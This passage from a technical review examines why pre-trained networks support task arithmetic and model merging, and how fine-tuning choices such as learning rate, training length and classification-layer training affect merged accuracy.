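The margin explanation is also relevant to the 2023 experiment. A randomly initialised network starts with no learned features, so every correct answer depends on a large share of a task vector's effect remaining after the vectors are added. Pre-training could therefore improve task addition partly by reducing how much each task vector must contribute to a correct answer.

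### A conflicting comparison

The largest comparison of pre-training methods so far contradicts Hazimeh and colleagues about CLIP. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned 14 vision transformers on each of the eight benchmark tasks and merged every pair of specialists from the same network, making 392 merges. They measured retention, the merged network's accuracy divided by the specialist's, averaged over the two tasks. The networks were pre-trained in five ways: CLIP-style training on captions, CLIP-style training followed by training on labels, supervised training on labels alone, DINO-style training, and reconstruction with MAE.

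Supervised and DINO-style networks retained the most accuracy, while the accuracy of CLIP-style networks collapsed. Adding all eight task vectors gave the same order. With α = 0.3, average accuracy was 52% for supervised networks, 45% for DINO-style ones and 10% for CLIP-style ones. At α = 0.5, these fell to 37%, 34% and 9%.

The conflict most likely comes from differences in fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues trained a randomly initialized classification layer together with the encoder, used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the usual one, and trained for 20 passes over each dataset. They also merged pairs at a fixed coefficient of 0.5 instead of searching for the best value. Based on the benchmark's image counts given earlier, 20 passes take about 2,100 steps on textures and 43,000 on house numbers, compared with 2,000 for every task in the standard recipe. Under the rough limit for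 AdamW, a weight could move about ten times as far as in the standard recipe on textures, and more than 200 times as far on house numbers.

The jointly trained layer alone can't explain CLIP's collapse, because Hazimeh and colleagues also trained a random layer together with CLIP's encoder for 2,000 steps and still got 47% on eight tasks. The most likely cause is therefore the longer or more intense fine-tuning. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that specialists trained for too long merge worse in both vision and language.

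Gröger and colleagues' explanation also involves the size of the updates. They argue that fine-tuning for classification changes the features of CLIP-style networks substantially, while networks with more specialised features produce smaller and more consistent task vectors. If so, their ranking reflects how far each network's weights move under a demanding fine-tuning recipe, and it may differ from a ranking of how well the networks separate tasks after updates of equal size.

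COMPASS is a score designed to predict which merges will succeed. It combines how often two specialist networks rank the same images as most alike with how unusual the original network's similarity rankings are among pre-trained networks. COMPASS had a correlation of 0.70 with retention. The cosine similarity between task vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.06, which is further evidence that orthogonality is the wrong thing to check.

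The choice of pre-trained network affected retention much more than the choice of tasks. Differences between networks accounted for 74% of the variance in retention, and differences between task pairs within a network accounted for 26%. This is good evidence that the starting weights affect merging, even among networks that have all had extensive pre-training. It is harder to say which feature of pre-training matters. Gröger and colleagues also trained a model to predict retention from labels such as the kind of pre-training, the network's size and the tasks. When they held out one kind of pre-training, the model's predictions for that kind had a rank correlation of −0.54 with the actual results, which is worse than random guessing.

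## Proposed reasons why pre-training separates tasks

The choice of pre-trained network clearly affects whether task vectors combine well, but comparisons so far have not identified what in the weights makes the difference. An explanation has to cover both why the effects of several task vectors add up and why each vector has so little effect on the network's outputs for other tasks' inputs. Researchers have proposed explanations based on separate features, flat regions of weight space and the addition of log-probabilities, but each covers only part of the problem, and none derives the separation of tasks from the pre-training process.

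### Different features for different tasks

Liu and colleagues propose that a good pre-trained network uses different internal features for different tasks, a property they call task-feature specialisation. A linear layer takes a list of numbers, h(x), and computes one feature, zk = wk · h(x), from each column wk of its weight matrix. It passes these features to later layers. A task uses feature k if a small change in zk would change the network's output on that task's images. Specialisation means that no two tasks use the same feature. In a layer with four features, for example, recognising cars might use features 1 and 2, and reading digits features 3 and 4.

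Liu and colleagues prove that specialisation removes interference in the linear regime. Through this layer, the digit vector changes a car score by

Σk (τdigits)k · ∇wk f(x; θ0)

where (τdigits)k is the part of the vector that alters column k. By the chain rule, each gradient is the score's sensitivity to the feature multiplied by the layer's input:

∇wk f(x; θ0) = (∂f/∂zk) h(x)

On car images the sensitivity to features 3 and 4 is zero, so it does not matter how much fine-tuning on digits changes those two columns. On digit images the sensitivity to features 1 and 2 is zero, so the digit loss has no gradient in those columns and fine-tuning on digits does not change them. Every term in the sum is therefore zero. If the same is true in every linear layer, the total interference is zero, apart from any that comes through the biases and normalisation weights, which the proof leaves out.

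In this argument, specialisation also makes the tangent kernel between a car image and a digit image zero, because the gradients at the two images are non-zero in different columns.

The proof is valid, but it requires specialisation in every layer, and this almost certainly fails in CLIP's last layer. That layer's features are the entries of the image vector. Ignoring the rescaling of the vectors, a class score is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the caption vector. Cars and digits could therefore use different features only if their caption vectors had non-zero entries in different positions. Specialisation is also unlikely in early layers, because they detect edges and simple textures, which most images contain.

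Liu and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning leaves some columns unchanged assumes plain gradient descent, where a tiny gradient produces a tiny update. The standard benchmark recipe uses AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so a column with very small but non-zero gradients can move about as far as any other. Approximate specialisation would therefore protect the columns less than the proof suggests.

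Liu and colleagues accept that specialisation rarely holds in practice, because real tasks share features. Linearised CLIP is also evidence against exact specialisation, because its eight task vectors interfere when added at full strength. It is still plausible that tasks share only some of their features. One could test this by measuring the sensitivity ∂f/∂zk for every feature on each task's images and checking how much the tasks overlap. Liu and colleagues instead measure the angles between weight columns.

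### Right angles between weight columns

They argue that specialisation makes columns used by different tasks orthogonal. They claim that features used by different tasks must be uncorrelated across a mixture of both tasks' images. They also assume that the layer's inputs are whitened, so the entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The covariance between features k and l is then the dot product of their columns, wk · wl, so uncorrelated features have orthogonal columns.

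The claim about correlation does not follow from specialisation. Liu and colleagues argue in their proof that if two features were correlated, changing one would change the other, and through it the output. This is wrong because the layer computes both features in parallel from the same input, so changing one has no effect on the other, however closely they vary together across images.

The conclusion can also fail. Suppose the layer's input h is a single number, equal to 1 on every image of task 1 and −1 on every image of task 2. The columns are w1 = 1 and w2 = −1, and the next layer passes on only positive features. On task 1 the features are 1 and −1, so only the first affects the output. On task 2 the signs are reversed, so only the second does. The tasks are perfectly specialised, and with equal numbers of images the input has mean 0 and variance 1, as the proof requires. Yet the angle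 between the two columns is 180°.

The assumption that inputs are whitened is also doubtful for a vision transformer. Liu and colleagues justify it by the network's normalisation layers, but these networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of one vector at a time and does not remove correlations between entries across images.

Liu and colleagues computed the angle between every pair of columns in each weight matrix of CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. In nearly all the matrices of the 12 transformer blocks, the angles cluster tightly around 90°. The distributions are broader in the two embedding layers, which encode the image patches and their positions. Liu and colleagues conclude that pre-training pushes the columns of each weight matrix towards orthogonality, even columns that serve the same task.

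Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, however. The cosine of the angle between two independent random vectors with n entries has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. In ViT-B/16 most columns have 768 entries, which gives

1/√768 ≈ 0.036, or about 2.1°

About two thirds of random pairs would therefore lie within 2.1° of a right angle, and about 95% within 4.1°. A histogram of the angles in an untrained encoder would also have a sharp peak at 90°. Liu and colleagues do not compare their results with an untrained encoder in the paper or its appendices, so the peak is not evidence that pre-training had any effect.

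In some layers, pre-training also has little room to make the columns more orthogonal than random ones. The first layer of each block's feed-forward part computes 3,072 features from 768 inputs, so it has 3,072 columns of 768 entries each, and at most 768 of them can be mutually orthogonal. Even in the best possible arrangement, the angles between columns typically deviate from 90° by about 1.8°, compared with 2.1° for random columns. The patch embedding's columns also have 768 entries, and their broader distribution of angles suggests that training made them less orthogonal than random columns.

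Liu and colleagues give a probabilistic argument for treating orthogonality as a sign of specialisation. If specialisation always produces orthogonality, Bayes' theorem gives

P(specialised | orthogonal) = P(specialised) / P(orthogonal)

Liu and colleagues note that the denominator, the probability that a network has orthogonal columns, is below 1, so seeing orthogonal columns must raise the probability of specialisation. The size of the increase depends on how common orthogonality is. With a prior of 20%, the probability rises to 50% if 40% of networks have orthogonal columns, but only to 20.2% if 99% do. They restrict the argument to well-trained networks, but these also start from random weights, and the near-right angles between their columns may be left over from initialisation.

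Random weight matrices also have nearly orthogonal columns, yet in the 2023 experiment with randomly initialised encoders, adding task vectors left accuracy at chance. Nearly orthogonal columns therefore cannot distinguish networks that support task arithmetic from those that do not. Liu and colleagues also use orthogonality as a fine-tuning penalty, OrthoReg, which may help for other reasons even if this account of pre-training is wrong.

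### Flat regions and short distances

Zhou and colleagues explain cross-task linearity by the shape of the network's output around θ0 and the distance between fine-tuned networks. Their bound comes from expanding one output of the network to second order around θ0. When they compare the output of the mixed weights with the mixture of the two outputs, the constant and linear terms cancel. What remains is

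f(mθi + (1 − m)θj) − [m f(θi) + (1 − m) f(θj)] ≈ −(m(1 − m)/2) (θi − θj)ᵀH(θi − θj)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ0. Replacing H with an upper limit C on its size gives the bound stated earlier. Halving the distance between the networks cuts the bound to a quarter, while halving the curvature cuts it only to a half.

This suggests how pre-training could help. A network that already has useful features needs only a small update for each task, and long training may also bring it to a region where its output has low curvature. But the theorem does not assume pre-training and would apply equally to an untrained network with a small C. Zhou and colleagues sometimes describe the condition as a flat loss landscape, but the bound concerns the curvature of the output. The two can differ because when a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, its loss can stay nearly constant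 while its scores change a good deal.

Additivity may not require much pre-training. Zhou and colleagues build on earlier experiments in which researchers trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies separately on the same task. If the shared phase was long enough, the loss stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the two copies' weights, and their features also mixed linearly.

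When two copies trained on the same task both perform well, this linearity guarantees that the merged network does too. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the outputs mix linearly and the loss is convex in the outputs, as standard classification losses are, the merged network's loss is at most the weighted average of the two original losses.

The guarantee is much weaker when the tasks differ. Suppose the traffic-sign specialist has a loss of 0.1 on traffic signs and the satellite specialist has a loss of 3.9 on the same images. Linearity ensures only that the network halfway between them has a loss of at most 2.0, so it could still be poor at reading signs. The bound on the mixing error has no term for the tasks, so it applies equally to two unrelated tasks and to two runs on the same task.

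Flatness and closeness could, however, extend a separation that already exists at θ0. To second order, adding τ2 to a network that already contains τ1 changes its output on task 1 by

τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0) + τ1ᵀHτ2 + ½ τ2ᵀHτ2

Specialised features would make the first term zero. The other two terms are the non-linear interference, which is small if the updates are short and the output curves little, as in a flat region. A network with both specialised features and a flat region would thus stay disentangled over a wider range of coefficients.

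### Adding log-probabilities

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, start from the outputs of language models instead of their weights. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Let pb be the base model's probabilities and pi those of a version fine-tuned on task i. Kumar and colleagues combine the models by

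log p̂ = log pb + Σi (log pi − log pb) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same shape as task addition with α = 1, except that log-probabilities take the place of weights.

The combination is provably correct if each fine-tuned model departs from the base model only at its own positions in the text. In the simplest example, the base model copies a string of letters, one fine-tuned model replaces every A with B, and another replaces every C with D. When the next letter to copy is an A, the second fine-tuned model gives the same output as the base model, so its difference from the base model is zero and the first alone determines the combined output. When the next letter is a C, the second alone determines it. The combined model therefore makes both replacements, although each fine-tuned model was trained to make only one.

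Further theorems relax the condition. The positions may depend on the text so far. For example, two specialists may apply different identities in a trigonometric proof, provided no step requires both specialists. The separation may also exist only after a smooth, reversible transformation of the outputs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this could cover two writing styles, which affect the whole text and have no positions of their own.

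The connection to weights is exact only for linear models. If each model is a matrix that multiplies its input, adding the changes to the matrices also adds the changes in their outputs, and these do not interfere if they affect different output coordinates. This separates tasks by output, whereas weight disentanglement separates them by input. A linear model can rarely separate tasks by input, because if another task's inputs span the whole input space, a task vector that has no effect on them has no effect on any input.

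For non-linear networks, Kumar and colleagues cite the definition of the task arithmetic property and treat it as the counterpart of their own condition. They do not show that adding weights adds log-probabilities. Approximate additivity of the kind Zhou and colleagues found could supply that step. If the changes in a network's final scores add, converting the scores to probabilities gives exactly the combination in the formula. But this would not explain whether each model's changes are confined to its own part of the problem.

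Kumar and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using one version fine-tuned on mathematics and another on programming. The figures are benchmark scores in percent.

| | Base | Programming | Mathematics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
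| HumanEval+ (programming) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combined model kept most of the mathematics specialist's skill and beat the programming specialist on both programming tests. The theorem's condition does not seem to explain this result. The mathematics model scored almost ten points above the base model on HumanEval+, so its fine-tuning clearly affected programming too. This overlap is probably why the combined model beat the programming specialist. When Kumar and colleagues combined more than two specialists, text quality dropped sharply because of unstable behaviour around the end-of-text token, which all the specialists use.

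These experiments add the models' outputs together and keep all the models running, so they do not test merging weights. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions do not explain why pre-training would produce the structure the theorem requires.

### Do separate functions use separate weights?

A simpler explanation is that each task has its own weights. It matters whether this means the weights that a task vector changes or the weights that a task's output depends on.

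| Kind of separation | Does it prevent interference between tasks? |
|---|---|
| Task vectors change different weights | No. In the toy network a·b·x, updates to a and to b still interact |
| Each task's output is unaffected by the weights that other vectors change, throughout the range of the updates | Yes, even in a non-linear network |
| Tasks use different features at θ0 | Only in the linear regime, since fine-tuning can make a task sensitive to features it did not use before |

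Feature separation implies weight separation in the linear layers, since each feature has its own column of weights, but tasks can also use separate weights while sharing a feature. For example, a single feature might add up all the pixels of an image, where one task's images are dark on the right and the other's are dark on the left. Both tasks use the feature, but each depends only on the weights for the half of its images that isn't dark. Weight disentanglement requires neither kind of separation, as the earlier toy network with weights u and v showed.

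Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the weights that hold a fine-tuned skill. They used a method called grafting, which copies selected weights from the fine-tuned network into the pre-trained one:

θ0 + γ ⊙ τ

Here γ is a mask with a 1 for every selected weight and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. To find the mask, they started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection to lower the loss on the task, without training the weights further.

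In RoBERTa-base, a mask of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, retained at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. With the larger training sets, the average score fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks. Masks of this size worked much worse when they were made from the weights that had moved most or from weights chosen at random.

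Retained accuracy somewhat overstates how much of the fine-tuning survived. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, grafting reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but about 91% of the improvement over guessing. Selecting the weights also uses the task's labels, so the selection itself may contribute some of the skill. Other small sets of weights may also be enough for the same task.

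The result also depends on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent in their main experiments. When they fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, they found no small mask that worked well until they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Most of the CLIP evidence for weight disentanglement comes from AdamW without such a penalty, so skills stored in a few weights are unlikely to explain why task arithmetic works there.

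Panigrahi and colleagues then trained one network on eight tasks at once and searched for a mask for each. The masks hardly overlapped, although similar tasks, such as two on the sentiment of reviews, shared more weights than others. Chance would also produce little overlap, since two random sets of 8,500 weights from a network of 85 million would have about one weight in common. The finding rules out a small group of weights that every task needs, but it is weak evidence that training separated the tasks into different parts of the network.

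The effects of the masks are better evidence. Grafting the weights for one task improved performance on that task and a few related ones, but not on the rest. Some effects ran in only one direction. The mask for MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, helped on a similar task with pairs of questions, but the mask for the question task did not help on MRPC. Panigrahi and colleagues also combined the masks for groups of tasks, which retained about 70% of the gains for those tasks with little benefit to others.

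With AdamW, a network trained on eight tasks together had masks that worked mainly on their own task, but networks trained on one task did not. This resembles weight disentanglement, though the joint training could have reduced any interference directly. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that having to do well on many tasks encourages a network to localise its skills. Pre-training on varied data might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

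Evidence from merged networks suggests that tasks do not use strictly separate weights. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) identifies which weights in the sum of several task vectors matter to each task. A considerable share matters to only one task, and some matter to none. Its merging method, Consensus Merging, discards the changes to both groups and keeps only the changes to weights that matter to at least two tasks.

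Removing the weight changes that are important to only one task improved on existing merging methods. This would have deleted every skill if each had its own weights, so much of the useful change must lie in weights that several tasks share. According to the paper, changes that benefit a single task interfere with all the others. A weight can therefore be important to only one task and still affect the output on another task's inputs, and separate masks alone cannot show whether it does.

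## What ordinary fine-tuning preserves and what it damages

Task vectors are the changes that fine-tuning makes to the pre-trained weights, so how well tasks stay separate depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on pre-training. One question is whether an update affects the network only on its own task's inputs. Another is whether the fine-tuned network remains a good starting point for further updates that stay separate.

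Fine-tuning on one task can change the network's outputs only on that task and still make the network a worse starting point for later fine-tuning. The earlier toy network outputs (1 + a + ab)x on task 1's inputs, with a = b = 0 after pre-training. Fine-tuning on task 1 raises a to 1 and need not change the output on any other input. Changing b had no effect on task 1 while a was 0, but with a = 1 the output is (2 + b)x, so later training on a task that uses b will also change the output on task 1.

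Most experiments concern confinement, and they usually measure accuracy after merging instead of the disentanglement error.

### Distance from the pre-trained weights

*DisTaC* tested what happens when one task vector is much longer than the others. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 made task vectors five to seven times longer after the same number of steps. When one of the eight benchmark specialists had such a vector, average accuracy after task addition fell from 70.4% to 63.6% on ViT-B/32 and from 84.0% to 78.6% on ViT-L/14. The specialists themselves were almost as accurate as before.

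Geometry explains part of this. If eight vectors are orthogonal, seven of length 1 and one of length 6, the long one supplies 36/43, or 84%, of the squared length of their sum. A coefficient α small enough for the long vector leaves the others with little effect, and a larger α moves the weights too far along the long vector. The difference in length would not matter in a perfectly disentangled network, because α = 1 would suit every task.

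The specialist's skill did not require the vector's extra length. Shrinking the vector and then briefly training the network to reproduce the original specialist's predictions restored accuracy after task addition to 70.0% on ViT-B/32.

Confidence affects accuracy after merging, as does distance. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be less than fully certain of the correct label, barely changed the ViT-B/32 specialists' accuracy but cut accuracy after task addition from 70.4% to 51.0%. Less certain specialists probably favor the correct label by a smaller margin, which is easier to lose when merging dilutes their updates, so some of this drop could occur without more interference.

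The standard benchmark covers only small weight updates. *Task Alignment* (2026) compares 20 CLIP classification tasks with four vision tasks that are more varied, all using base-size vision transformers. The longest CLIP task vector has length 2.79, while the shortest of the other four has length 12. Success on the CLIP tasks is therefore weak evidence that much larger updates will also combine well.

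### Learning rate

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took the success of low learning rates as a sign that task arithmetic works best close to θ0. Later experiments suggest that a rate can also be too low. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on RESISC45 and on the satellite-image dataset FMoW, then merged the two specialists. The best learning rate was 0.00003, three times the benchmark's usual value, which gave a normalised accuracy of 85.9% with task addition. Accuracy was also less sensitive to the scaling coefficient at this rate than at lower ones. Specialists trained at 0.0001 merged worst with all the others.

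This is limited evidence about separation. Both tasks use images taken from above, so training on one may help with the other. Normalised accuracy also depends on how good the specialists are, which changes with the learning rate. Longer updates might also do more harm with eight tasks than with two.

Zhang and colleagues explain the optimum by the amount of randomness in training, which they approximate as

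η / (B(1 − μ))

where η is the learning rate, B the number of images per step and μ the momentum, which controls how much each step depends on earlier ones. In small image networks, merging helped most at intermediate values of this ratio. But those experiments merged networks trained on the same task. They show when two solutions to one problem average well, not when updates for different tasks leave each other alone.

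### Number of steps

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* provides the most detailed evidence on training length, using specialists trained for 2 to 2,048 steps. The vision results cover the usual eight tasks and the language results cover seven. The table gives average accuracy after task addition, in percent.

| Network | Best number of steps | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy at 2,048 steps |
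|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 256 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 512 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| T5-Base | 256 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| BERT-base | 128 | 68.6 | 64.0 |
| ViT-B/32 with LoRA | 128 | 67.0 | 61.1 |

The specialists kept improving while their merges got worse. On ViT-B/32, their average accuracy rose from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048.

Greater distance alone cannot explain the decline, because the experimenters chose a new scaling coefficient α for each training length. If extra training had lengthened all the task vectors by the same factor, a smaller α would have recovered the earlier merged network. The extra training must therefore have changed the vectors' directions or lengthened some much more than others.

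Longer training did not reduce the performance of a plain average of the eight fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 specialists. Averaging is task addition with α fixed at 1/8, which is probably too small when the task vectors are short, so longer training can compensate by lengthening them.

The paper attributes the decline to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for more than half of the total loss. To measure memorisation, the researchers compared a network's confidence in an image's correct label with and without that image in the training set. For hard images, the difference rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, while for easy ones it stayed near zero. The hardest 30% of images also made up over half of those that a specialist classified correctly but the merged network did not.

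Late training clearly goes mostly toward fitting hard images, but whether this causes interference is less certain. Hard images probably have narrow margins, so a merged network would misclassify many of them even if merging only shrank each update. Leaving the hardest images out of training made the merged networks worse.

The paper directly measures interference in weights, not outputs. For each pair of tasks, it compares the 20% of weights that changed most in each. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the overlap between these sets rose only from 28.75% to 29.53%. The share of weights in either set that changed in opposite directions rose from 7.77% to 8.03%. This second increase came from the larger overlap, because about 46% of the shared weights changed in opposite directions at both lengths. A measure of the average squared change grew more than sixfold, but mainly because the vectors got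 longer. Merging clearly got worse over this period, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to interference without measuring the disentanglement error.

Newer evidence from language models is mixed. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They used LoRA and saved checkpoints at up to five times the number of steps that minimized validation loss.

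The effect of longer training depended on the merging method. With simple averaging, accuracy peaked early in training and was 14 to 23 points lower in the longest runs. TIES drops small weight changes and, for each remaining weight, combines only the changes that agree with the prevailing sign. It improved by 2.5 to 8.7 points when training continued past the validation optimum. The effect on task addition was between these two and varied widely between subjects.

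Kozodoi and colleagues argue that TIES removes the noise that long training adds. But in the earlier LoRA experiments on ViT-B/32, long training hurt TIES most, lowering its score from a best of 66.9% to 50.7%. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and higher-rank LoRA updates explain the difference. Their version of TIES also kept half of the weight changes, while the earlier one kept at most 30%. Even in their own study, training for three times as many steps as the validation optimum raised the share of harmful requests that the TIES merge refused from 53.5% to 68.5% for the largest model, but lowered it from 36.0% to 16.5% for the middle one.

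Training specialist models for longer often makes task addition worse, but this does not hold for merging in general. A theoretical upper bound in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) implies an optimal number of training steps and includes a penalty that grows with the square of the learning rate. Because it is only an upper bound, the number of steps that minimizes it may not be the best in practice.

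### Task vectors as gradients

An analysis of gradients helps explain why short training can be enough. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, study full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the whole training set and one epoch is therefore one step. If Lt is the loss on task t, the task vector after one epoch is exactly

τt = −η∇Lt(θ0)

Adding the task vectors then gives

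θ0 + α Σt τt = θ0 − αη Σt ∇Lt(θ0)

This is the same network that one step of joint training on all the tasks would produce with a learning rate of αη.

The equality fails from the second epoch, because each specialist computes its next gradient at its own weights, while joint training computes all the gradients at shared weights. Expanding the gradients around θ0 shows that after two epochs the merged network differs from the jointly trained one by

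αη² Σt Ht (∇Lt − α Σs ∇Ls)

plus terms of order η³. Here Ht is the matrix of second derivatives of task t's loss at θ0. The difference is small if the learning rate is low and the losses curve gently.

For feed-forward networks with bounded weights and inputs, Zhou and colleagues derive a bound on the second-order coefficient after any number of epochs. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs, so it is less informative for long training runs, and it does not cover the terms of order η³.

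In experiments on seven image tasks with practical training methods, merging models fine-tuned on separate tasks for one epoch gave accuracies comparable to merging them after convergence. The gradients in the first five epochs also had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, so early training largely set the direction of the updates.

The theorem does not apply exactly to these runs because one epoch takes many steps. In the benchmark's usual set-up, it takes about 26 on the texture dataset and 533 on house numbers. AdamW also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the equality with ordinary joint gradient descent fails even after a single step. One epoch is therefore not a natural stopping point for every dataset, though the results agree with the finding that a few hundred steps can be enough.

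The equality shows how merging can work without weight disentanglement. For two tasks and a small step, the loss on task 1 falls by approximately

αη ( ‖∇L1‖² + ∇L1 · ∇L2 )

Adding both vectors therefore improves task 1 unless the gradients conflict strongly. Task 2's vector does not have to leave the outputs on task 1 unchanged for this to hold, and it may even improve them.

The theorem also applies to a randomly initialised network, where a single step of joint training achieves little. It explains why combining short updates works like joint training, but not why a pre-trained network can gain so much from short updates.

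### Training the classification layer first

A network without a text encoder needs a new classification layer for each task. If this layer starts with random weights and trains together with the encoder, the encoder partly adapts to those weights. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on pictures of stop signs and the layer's random weight for it is −1, so the score for "stop" is −1. Training could fix the score by changing the feature to −1. A merged encoder that contains only 30% of this change has a feature value of 0.4, so the score is −0.4 and still has the wrong sign. If the layer trains first, its weight can become positive and the feature need not change.

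Hazimeh and colleagues compared the two procedures on the eight benchmark tasks. The encoders barely differ when each is tested on its own task, so the damage from joint training appears only after merging. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Encoder | Specialists, layer first | Specialists, trained together | Merged, layer first | Merged, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 92.6 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 47.0 |
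| CLIP ViT-L, LAION-2B | 95.8 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 70.9 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16, IN21k | 91.7 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 55.5 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, IN1k | 90.6 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 27.9 |

Training the layer first is clearly better than joint training, but the gap does not measure how much interference it prevents. The trained layers account for most of the accuracy in the layer-first results, while jointly trained layers are fitted to features that the merged encoder does not produce. This mismatch may explain much of the loss in accuracy after joint training, since the disentanglement maps still show sizeable areas of low error.

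### Network size, number of tasks and overlap

Larger networks seem to tolerate ordinary fine-tuning better. Training for 2,048 steps instead of the best number lowered accuracy after task addition by 2.9 points for ViT-B/32 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Training the layer and encoder together led to a drop of 43 points for the base-size CLIP encoder and 22 for the large one. But size doesn't remove the problem, since *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* found that accuracy after task addition also peaked and then declined for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. Part of the advantage may be that larger networks are more capable before fine-tuning and so depend less on the task vectors.

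Adding more tasks makes merging harder. Merging two task vectors kept almost all of the specialists' accuracy in the original experiments, while merging eight kept considerably less in those by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. With T tasks, T − 1 other vectors can disturb each task's output. If their effects are similar in size but unrelated in direction, the total disturbance grows with √(T − 1). At a fixed α, it is then about 2.6 times as large for eight tasks as for two, and 4.4 times as large for twenty. If the effects all point the same way, these factors rise to 7 and 19. Lowering α limits the disturbance but also leaves less of each task's own update.

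Hazimeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as they merged more tasks in a supervised ViT-B/16 whose layers had been trained together with the encoder. When they merged many tasks, a larger encoder or more pre-training data improved accuracy only slightly.

Overlap between tasks has a less predictable effect. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged all 190 pairs from 20 image tasks and tried to predict the merged models' normalised accuracy from 28 measures of the two specialists' weights, features and gradients. The combined measures correlated with accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70, and gradient alignment was the most consistent predictor across merging methods. Other measures varied in importance from one method to another, and a few had opposite effects. This counts against the idea that an update's mergeability is independent of its partners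 and the merging method.

Gradient alignment is a different property from weight disentanglement. If two tasks' gradients point the same way, a small step for one also improves the other. The merged network can then be accurate even though each task vector changes outputs on the other task's images, because those changes help. If the tasks have conflicting labels or different classes, such changes could do harm. The definition of weight disentanglement doesn't cover shared inputs, and for similar but separate inputs it doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones.

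### Training beyond the task vectors

Merging can change the pre-trained network only by a combination of the task vectors, however well the coefficients are chosen. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, tested how much this restriction limits performance. They held out 10% of each task's training data and used it not only to choose coefficients, as is common, but also to train all the weights of the merged network with gradient descent.

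On nine image tasks with ViT-B/32, this further training raised average accuracy by 17.7 points after task addition, 19.8 after TIES, and 9.1 after TSV-M, which reduces overlap between the main directions of each layer's updates before combining them. The starting merges apparently used untuned coefficients, either all 1 or all one over the number of tasks. Better coefficients improved every method, so they might have provided some of this gain without further training.

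Yang and colleagues then split each change into a part inside the span of the task vectors (the set of all their weighted sums) and a part perpendicular to it. Adding only the part inside the span changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for every method, so the gains required directions outside the span. They did not test the perpendicular part alone.

Most of the change lies outside the span of the task vectors, as expected, because nine vectors span at most nine dimensions in a space of more than 80 million. A random change would have an outside part roughly 3,000 times as long as its inside part, but after task addition the ratio was only about 11. The accuracy test is more informative than the lengths, though it does not rule out better networks in the span. The inside part of this training run did not lead to one, but a direct search over coefficients did improve the merges.

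Further training still outperformed the best coefficients the team found, even with one labelled image per class. The team also tried adding a single gradient direction to the span and sampling networks at random from the enlarged region. With task addition on ViT-B/32, the five best samples averaged 68.8%, compared with 65.1% for the best coefficients. The method improved on the best coefficients by only half a point on ViT-B/16 and did slightly worse on one of the language models.

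A merged network can fall short because the fine-tuned networks it combines interfere with each other, or because a better network lies outside their span. Merging also requires more than it appears to if choosing the coefficients requires labelled data from every task. On the image tasks, training the original pre-trained network on that same data beat task addition and TIES with tuned coefficients. Starting this training from a merged network worked better still, so the fine-tuned networks were useful, but mainly as a starting point for a short period of joint training. This option requires labels and enough computing power for further training.

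The gains from further training do not measure disentanglement. Merging nine task vectors with α = 1/9 gives each task only a ninth of its update, so even in a perfectly disentangled network, further training can improve all nine tasks without removing any interference. In another network, the same training might repair interference or learn the tasks again from the labels. Separating these cases would require measuring, before further training, how often each vector changes predictions on the other tasks' images.

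### Fine-tuned networks as starting points

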